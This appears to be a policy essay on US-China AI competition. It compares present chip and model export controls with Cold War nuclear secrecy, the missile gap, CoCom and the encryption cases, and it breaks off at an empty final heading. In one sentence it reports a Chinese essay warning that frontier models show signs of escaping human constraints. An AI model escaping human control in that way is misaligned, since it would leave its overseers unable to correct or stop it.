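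Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, thinks talk of a race obscures what AI is for in China. Since 1978 its leaders have treated science as the engine of development and of a strong state, which Bequelin connects to a history of foreign aggression and internal collapse. The authorities also need to keep control of a huge, quickly changing society. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of the constraints they face. Those constraints make it hard to infer developers' aims from their behavior, since a company without enough chips to pursue superintelligence will look uninterested in it whether or not it is.

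In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese leaders who believe the essay have a reason to want an agreement, but also a reason to fear an American lead more than before, and perhaps to start racing, which critics say they are not doing now. One essay is not enough evidence to tell which reason will matter more to them.

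### The missile gap

American officials and politicians have badly misjudged a race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit with a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later a panel of experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower the Gaither report, a secret study of the country's defenses. The report warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959, and it recommended $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a full year's defense budget.

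Eisenhower resisted most of the spending and refused to publish the report, but its main conclusions reached the Washington Post within weeks. Intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In early 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a buildup, tended to give the highest figures. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign that year.

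The gap was in America's favor. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely bases, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four, and the United States had dozens.

Secrecy on both sides prolonged the mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and few outsiders could check. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt him, because American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But he could not explain his doubts without admitting to the flights. Voters heard from leaks and speeches that America was frighteningly far behind, and they heard almost none of the evidence against it. When Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately in February 1961 that there was no gap, the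 White House disowned the remark. The administration had already sped up its missile programs by the time it said publicly, in October, that America was ahead. Historians count the resulting imbalance among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Kennedy said the United States was falling behind, whereas most people who make the lead argument today say it is ahead but could be overtaken. Outsiders can also test Chinese models for themselves, which nobody could do with Soviet missiles. And governments sometimes underestimate their rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA thought the most likely date for such a test was 1953.

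Missiles were also easier to count. A photograph can nearly prove that a launcher exists, but a photograph of Horinger's cooling towers can't show what the computers there are training. The best models may be inside labs, where neither the public nor the other government can test them. Secret systems could therefore create an "AI gap" in either direction, and officials who claim there is one would be as hard to contradict as those who claimed a missile gap.

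Waiting for better evidence may also be riskier with AI than it was with missiles. The United States could take until 1961 to learn the truth about the missile gap without losing its ability to retaliate, and missiles could not be used to design better missiles. If AI does start to speed up AI research, a government may have to act before it has evidence as good as the satellite photographs.

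## Did secrecy keep the United States ahead in the Cold War?

The United States misjudged Soviet missiles partly because both governments hid the facts. Since the Second World War, it had kept its nuclear work more secret than any earlier science, so nuclear weapons are the fullest test of whether secrecy protects a lead. Keeping the bomb's design from Moscow would probably have extended the American lead by a year or two. But the government also kept secret its arguments about policy, the mistreatment of hospital patients, and facts that Moscow already knew.

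### Secret from birth

*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, describes how Congress, and eventually President Harry Truman, rejected a postwar bill that the Army had helped draft, because it gave the military too much power over atomic technology. The law that passed instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed the Senate's approval.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also created a state monopoly. The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and every plant that could produce enough for a bomb. Companies could run the plants under contract, but nobody could patent an invention useful only for making weapons or their fuel. The FBI had to investigate anyone who wanted access to secret information.

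The Act called this information "restricted data" and defined it as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing nuclear fuel or using it for power. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, so lawyers later called it "born secret". It stayed secret until an official decided to release it, whereas under ordinary classification information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

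According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the rigid controls of the wartime Manhattan Project. It also told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the exchange of ideas that science needs. But Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the original bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information" in the final law.

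In principle the definition covered a private citizen's own ideas. The government relied on it in 1979, when Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for a magazine. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts how the government sued Morland, the editors and the publisher, then dropped the case. By then others had started to publish similar material. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether an idea can be born secret.

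The Act also shut out allies. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, but it barred the United States from exchanging even industrial information with them until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Most members of Congress did not know that President Franklin Roosevelt had secretly promised Britain cooperation in 1943. In 1949 a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter reported that a senator had accused the administration of breaking its word to Congress merely by discussing a new partnership with the two countries. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some sharing. Britain had to repeat much of the work but still tested its own bomb a year later.

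### What Fuchs gave away

The American monopoly lasted until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote about the period in Scientific American. His article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), reports that most American atomic scientists expected at the end of the war that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. It took four years and six weeks from the first American test. The scientists' estimate was much more accurate than that of the CIA, which had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1953. Many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or had never heard it.

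Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Classification could not have stopped Fuchs, because he was cleared to know what he gave away. The vetting failed because the Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

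In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had sped up the Soviet atomic program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who used Soviet sources, estimated one to two years. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the time saved is hard to determine because the program's pace depended largely on its uranium supply. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the program, also distrusted the stolen information and used much of it to check his own scientists' work.

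If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy about the design would have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six. The extra time would have been valuable, because Joseph Stalin, who approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, might have been more cautious without a bomb. But secrecy could not have preserved the monopoly for long, because the explosions over Japan had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb would work.

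### Deciding on the hydrogen bomb

Truman at first wanted to keep quiet about the Soviet test because he feared a panic. His advisers persuaded him to announce it, and there was no panic. But the argument about how to respond took place in secret.

The most ambitious proposal was a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen that releases energy when its atoms fuse. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion larger, with no upper limit. The physicist Edward Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, wanted to build it, though nobody yet knew whether it would work.

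The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the nine met on October 29 and 30, 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of those present supported a crash program. They thought the weapon would mainly be useful for killing civilians, and that the United States could already retaliate with its atomic bombs. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted to renounce it unconditionally and warned that it could become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge to renounce the weapon, and expected the United States to be able to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

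The advisers also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement would describe the destruction the weapon could cause and might name deuterium as the fuel, but it would leave out how to ignite the bomb and the role of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. This would have told voters what the decision was about without helping Soviet engineers build the bomb.

The five commissioners reported to Truman on November 9. The chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed developing the Super at that time, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow through secret channels first and build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Lilienthal's memorandum, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, records that all five considered public discussion necessary and desirable. They thought general discussion would give away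 no secrets because the principles were so well known. They also thought the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb as fast as the United States.

McMahon disagreed with Lilienthal about the bomb but agreed that the public should debate it. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes a 5,000-word letter in which McMahon urged Truman to take the whole question to the people. Leading figures on both sides therefore wanted a public debate, but Truman tried to prevent one.

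By then Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, had already revealed the secret on television. On November 1 he argued on a program that there was not too much atomic secrecy, because scientists could not keep quiet. As an example of a top secret, he said they were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), hardly anyone noticed until the Washington Post reported it on November 18. Truman was furious and told McMahon and the attorney general to stop the leaks.

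Secrecy also kept people involved in the decision from learning one another's views. Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. In their working group, the military saw all of the commission's technical information but shared almost none of its own estimates of what the Super would be good for. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote a critique of the scientists' report. Lilienthal asked permission to show it to the scientists, but Truman considered it confidential advice, so they could not answer it.

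Congress knew little more. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). On January 20 they heard from General Omar Bradley and a Pentagon official behind closed doors, and McMahon told reporters only that they had discussed national defense. A week later they questioned the commissioners. The more than 500 other members of Congress had to rely largely on newspapers. By mid-January the newspapers had a reasonably accurate outline of the dispute, but they did not have the scientists' report, which the government kept secret until 1974.

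On January 31, Truman's three advisers brought him a recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted less than ten minutes. Lilienthal began to explain why he thought the country relied too heavily on weapons of mass destruction, but Truman interrupted. Truman said a quiet examination would have been possible without Senator Johnson's remark, but people were now so excited that he had no choice.

*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman forbade the release of any further official information about the project without his approval (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). The scientific advisers had to keep silent while everyone else argued.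 According to The New York Review of Books, Truman issued another secret order in early March, this time for an all-out effort.

An open debate might well have ended the same way. Wellerstein thinks Congress and the public strongly favored the bomb, and Truman was probably right that the leak had forced his hand. But the public had heard about the weapon, not why the government's own experts thought it would add little to American security. In a talk that March, reprinted in *The hell bomb*, the physicist and former commission member Robert Bacher complained that many Americans had fallen for the fallacy "that in secrecy there is security". He said voters needed information to make intelligent decisions.

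The silence also kept little from Moscow. On February 2, two days after the announcement, the commissioners learned that Fuchs was a spy. He had taken part in discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and Moscow had known of the idea for years. The physicist Hans Bethe later judged that what Fuchs knew about the bomb was of little use, because the early design did not work.

### Would restraint have cost the lead?

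York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the scientists' advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead regardless. He assumes that the United States would have kept improving its ordinary atomic bombs, as the scientists wanted. In November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, at least about as powerful as the first Soviet bomb to use some fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. In York's scenarios, the Soviet test alarms the Americans into starting a crash program of their own, with better computers than they had in 1950.

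| Scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

At worst, the United States would have been about five months behind. York thinks this would not have mattered, because a country typically needs several years after a successful test to build a large number of weapons. Production capacity would have mattered much more than the date of the first test, and the United States had more of it.

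In York's most probable alternative, the Soviet bomb comes later because Soviet scientists would not have had the American test of 1952 to spur them on or its fallout to analyze. Soviet scientists later said they had failed to get anything useful from the fallout. They apparently found the design without it, which makes York's worst case more likely than he thought. Andrei Sakharov, who helped find the design, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This suggests that restraint would not have stopped the Soviet program, though York's argument does not assume that it would have.

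York's reasoning about restraint also applies to secrecy. If a few months' difference in the date of the first test mattered little, then a secret that delayed a rival by a few months also mattered little. The lead depended mostly on factories, reactors and the stockpile they had already produced.

### Two scientists the United States pushed out

Secrecy requires officials to decide whom to trust, and they can use that power against someone whose advice they dislike. Strauss, who was chairman of the commission by 1953, believed that American security required more and bigger nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer thought they would drive an arms race and wanted the public to discuss the policy. The foreword to McMillan (2018), *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes how hostile Strauss was to that call for discussion.

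The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring. Some of the charges concerned his left-wing friends and a false story he had told security officers during the war, which were legitimate matters for a security inquiry, but the charges also covered his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Time's *National Affairs* printed an exchange in which the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, quoted Oppenheimer a line from the scientists' secret report and got him to agree that the report opposed the whole program, not just a crash effort. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and Robb could use classified papers that those lawyers weren't cleared to read.

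The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting, a day before the clearance was due to expire. The majority dropped the charge about the hydrogen bomb and based its decision on his character and associations. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. In the intervening decades, other government scientists could learn from his case that giving unwelcome advice could lose them their clearances.

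The case of Qian Xuesen did more direct damage to the American lead. Qian came from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him under restrictions for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China.

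Qian went on to lead China's missile program. China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Dan Kimball, who had been a senior Navy official when the case began, called driving Qian out "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China would have built missiles without him, and Soviet engineers gave it a good deal of help until 1960. But the U.S. government never produced good evidence that Qian was a spy, and in trying to protect its secrets, it gave a rival one of the few people who could organize such a program.

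### Secrets kept from patients

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how the body retains it. The doctors apparently told almost none of the patients what the injections contained. In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and many other cases. The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to do harm.

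The committee found that officials had sometimes kept experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In an April 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such work as secret. Wartime secrecy about plutonium had a military purpose, because the metal's existence was a clue to the bomb. But the government had made plutonium public by 1947, so releasing the documents would mainly have given new information to the patients, their families and their lawyers.

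Congress had created the commission responsible for this policy to keep atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. But civilian control gave no protection when the commission could decide for itself what to hide. In *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, published in The National Interest, Wellerstein describes a broader pattern of officials using foreign threats to justify acts inconsistent with the country's values.

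### The turn toward openness

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In 1982 the Pentagon's objections led scientists to withdraw about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Panel members with clearances heard secret intelligence briefings.

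The Corson report, published that September, found that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that very little of it came from open science. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research, and it thought better research required free communication. It would have restricted unclassified university research only if four conditions all held:

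1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally good controls.

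In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan turned much of this into policy in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive says that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research for national security, it has to classify the research. Officials therefore have to make a formal decision and can't just pressure a university to keep its results quiet. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed the policy in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

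The policy was a bet that America would gain more from open research than the Soviet Union would, and the Soviet failure to keep up in computing suggests that it did. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Soviet economy had many other problems, but it does show that the United States could win a long technological contest while its universities published nearly everything.

Government secrecy was harder to reduce. A bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported unanimously in 1997 that secrecy is a form of regulation. Moynihan pointed out that citizens can read ordinary regulations but can't find out what secrecy forbids them to know. The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public's interest before classifying anything and normally ending classification after ten years, but Congress never passed it. RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 11*, on Wellerstein's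 book about nuclear secrecy, notes that the end of the Cold War brought no particular break in how the system developed.

Venona, the Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence cables, especially troubled Moynihan. The project had led investigators to Fuchs, and Moscow knew about it from its spies by 1949. The American public did not officially learn of the cables until 1995. During the worst years of the anti-communist scare, the American government was therefore withholding evidence from its own citizens about who had spied, even though the Soviet government knew the Americans had that evidence.

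### What carries over to AI

Compute plays roughly the same role in AI that uranium and reactors played in building the bomb. The Soviet Union stole plans for the bomb but still had to make the plutonium, and a lab that learns a rival's training methods still needs chips. In both cases, controlling scarce physical goods probably protects a lead better than trying to keep ideas secret.

Stolen model weights, by contrast, are a finished product, and the American lead in AI models is much shorter than the nuclear monopoly was. A theft that saved China a year would erase that lead, whereas the Soviet Union was still four years behind even with Fuchs's help. The case for guarding weights is therefore even stronger than it was for bomb designs. Aschenbrenner's proposal to lock down the labs' researchers is harder to justify, because many of the best researchers in American labs were born in China,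 and a government that treated them as it treated Qian could lose them to China.

The Corson panel's conditions also suggest keeping secrecy about AI narrow. AI easily meets the first condition, since discoveries become products within months, and its use in hacking probably meets the next two. The last is harder to meet because Chinese labs are only months behind. Even if the United States is the only source of the newest methods, it won't be for long. A lab has good reason to keep those methods secret for a while, but restricting them for decades would be hard to justify.

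The biggest difference from 1949 is that private firms now hold the secrets. The state owned the technology then. The Senate had confirmed the commissioners, and the law required them to keep the Joint Committee informed. That committee knew about the hydrogen bomb before the public did and could question the people in charge. No committee of Congress has a comparable right to know what OpenAI or Anthropic has built. Their employees can resign and talk, within the limits of their contracts, but a model that a lab keeps to itself can be as hidden as the hydrogen bomb was.

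The later reforms do little about corporate secrecy. Directive 189's definition of fundamental research excludes companies' proprietary work, and the Moynihan Commission's proposals were about government files. When the government relies on a private lab, corporate and government secrecy can also reinforce each other, because the company can withhold information as a trade secret and officials can withhold it on national security grounds.

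Oppenheimer's committee had a better way to decide what the public should know. Labs could keep their weights and newest training methods secret and still disclose what their models can do and what went wrong in testing. The government could publish the rules it applies to labs, which it has declined to do with its framework for testing frontier models. It could reasonably withhold some test questions, since a lab could train a model to answer them, but that doesn't justify withholding the standard a model has to meet.

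## Do export controls stay aimed at the rival?

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a government can keep scarce goods from a rival more easily than it can keep ideas from one. American export law covers both. A ban on shipping a chip to China mostly affects the buyer and the seller, but a ban on sharing knowledge with foreigners also affects everyone in American labs and universities who works with them.

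### How the law works

Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign trade and has delegated much of it to the president. For technology with both civilian and military uses, it did so most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that earlier export laws did expire, and that presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going for nearly all of the 24 years before 2018.

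The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It publishes a list of controlled items, and a company looks up the item and the destination to see whether it needs a license. Other departments can review the application. They have 90 days to settle any disagreement, but there is no deadline once a case reaches the president. Even an unlisted item may need a license if the buyer is a foreign military or a weapons program.

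The deemed-export rule extends export controls to knowledge. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a lab may need a license to show a Chinese engineer a design that her American colleague can see freely. Permanent residents are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed 1,320 deemed-export license applications in 2019, and 44 percent were for Chinese nationals. Deemed-export applications made up only 4 percent of all export license applications.

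BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026, BIS used one against Anthropic's models.

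Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider comments and, if someone sues, persuade a judge that the rule is not arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of this. Before amending the export regulations, the president must still notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain why. But a letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so officials could argue that this duty does not apply. The company can sue on constitutional grounds or argue that officials have exceeded their authority under the Act, but it can't use the ordinary way to challenge an agency's decision.

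The published list is fairly accountable, since anyone can read it and ask Congress to change it. The letters are much less accountable, though the same office issues both under the same law.

### CoCom's long list

The longest test of export controls against a rival began in 1949, when the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the communist countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as having no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions. Members met weekly in Paris to consider exceptions to the embargo, and any member could block one.

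CoCom kept its list and its debates secret. One suggested reason was that publicity might have forced some European members to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws. The secrecy mainly kept European voters from debating the policy. It hid little from Moscow, since several members published almost identical national lists.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. The United States controlled more items than its allies did. A National Academies panel, in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, estimated that up to half of the country's non-military manufactured exports in 1985 went out under some kind of license. Ninety percent of license applications were for exports to non-communist countries. An American customs officer abroad told the panel that his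 office spent most of its time "chasing after PCs".

The panel concluded that controls raised Soviet costs and caused delays but rarely stopped a determined effort to get the technology. The Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it bought illegally, and in a typical year it got only about a third of what it wanted. But 70 percent of the Western items it did acquire were under some form of control.

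One failure had serious military effects. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine tools and control software that made its submarines quieter, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. They still think CoCom broadly worked. The Soviet Union also wasted much of what it obtained, because its ministries bid against each other for the same computers. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* likewise credits the computer embargo with disadvantaging the Soviet Union.

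The costs were also in dispute. The panel estimated that the American economy lost 188,000 jobs and $9.3 billion in sales because of controls in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, denounced the study. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cited a Pentagon figure of $20 billion to $50 billion a year for what Soviet acquisitions cost Western defense budgets. The panel had found no support for that figure in the text of the Pentagon's report. The report's detailed estimate, based on 79 especially sensitive cases out of 2,000, was $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year in Soviet savings. This suggests that most of the benefit came from controlling a few important technologies, and that the rest of the long list mostly added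 costs.

The rival can also change. In 1983, the United States opened its advanced technology to China while still restricting sales to the Soviet Union, according to the Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and no member of the looser arrangement that replaced it can veto another's sales.

### When publishing counted as exporting

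CoCom's costs at home were mostly commercial, but the controls on encryption restricted what Americans could publish. The government had a serious reason for them, because American intelligence agencies read foreign messages and strong encryption would make that harder.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" the paper, the source code or even instructions in English. Later Commerce Department rules treated putting encryption code on the internet as an export if a foreigner could reach it. In practice this covered nearly all online publication of such code, even when it was meant for Americans, although the same code printed in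 a book needed no license.

The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas to each other, as economists use graphs. Officials had unlimited discretion to refuse a license, no deadline applied once a case reached the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges also cited evidence that people in the field were censoring themselves. Software companies, for example, kept quiet about the licensing process because they depended on the officials who ran it. AI companies that need export licenses have the same reason to keep quiet today.

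In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and granted a rehearing before more judges. President Bill Clinton had already loosened the controls in 1996 after companies complained of lost sales, according to Brookings' *A Brief History of U.S. Encryption Policy*, and his administration announced a much larger relaxation two weeks before the court's order. That relaxation took effect in January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes it as the result of a long struggle between the government and the computer industry. The rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003, but another appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

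The controls had also made Americans less secure. Companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and much software kept supporting it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it, a flaw known as FREAK.

If the US government tried to stop a lab from publishing model weights, the lab could make a version of Bernstein's argument. The government would be in a stronger position than in 1999, because the judges then relied on the fact that people read source code, whereas nobody can read weights. Papers about how to train a model are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish.

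### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories without a license, so an American working at one had to get a license or leave. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) reports that officials had sent notices to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD about six weeks earlier. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, but new rules in October 2023 restricted those chips too.

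In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for chip sales to most of the world, with limits for each country, and it created the first controls on model weights. Those controls exempted models whose weights anyone could download, which avoided a repeat of the Bernstein dispute. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) calls the framework ambitious. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (dates from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

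Formally repealing the rule took another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which requirements still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a license. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese firms had been getting chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

The administration's policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, needed a license. In July it decided to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200. BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License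 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The government also wanted 25 percent of the H200's price. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the new policy required the chips to pass through an American laboratory for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country. The government therefore earns money from sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

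In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese labs had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, which the older rules barely covered. Since November 19, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

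The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), one expert calls this unheard of.

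The rule's text is public, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027, although the Act does not require it to take comments or to defend the rule in court. Cloud companies have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but the rule does not restrict what Americans can read, publish or build. The chip rules have stayed more clearly aimed at the rival than any other measure in this history.

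### Do the controls slow Chinese labs?

Some of the best evidence that export controls stay aimed at the rival comes from Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged in a technical report that one of its models had less world knowledge than the best American ones because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. The controls on chipmaking machines have probably had the largest effect, since Huawei still can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

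DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous in early 2025 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls and could sell in China until the 2023 rules banned them. Many people concluded from the model's success that the controls had failed. But the model showed how much a lab could do with good engineering and chips that the first controls had missed, and it revealed little about how a lab would manage without such chips.

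Smuggling is harder to dismiss. It has brought many Nvidia chips into China despite the restrictions, and American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting some of them. Galeev and Sastry add that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei. Smuggling shows that enforcement is weak, but also that Chinese buyers can't easily replace American chips with their own, or they wouldn't buy smuggled ones. The Soviet Union, which paid double for Western technology, couldn't easily replace it either.

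China also has ways to fight back that the Soviet Union lacked. It dominates the supply of rare earth metals, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. This was part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on rare earths. Galeev and Sastry also point out that CoCom had most of the leading industrial countries on its side, whereas the United States has to build a coalition during the contest.

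Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese labs and raised their costs, but have not kept their models more than months behind.

### Sell or withhold?

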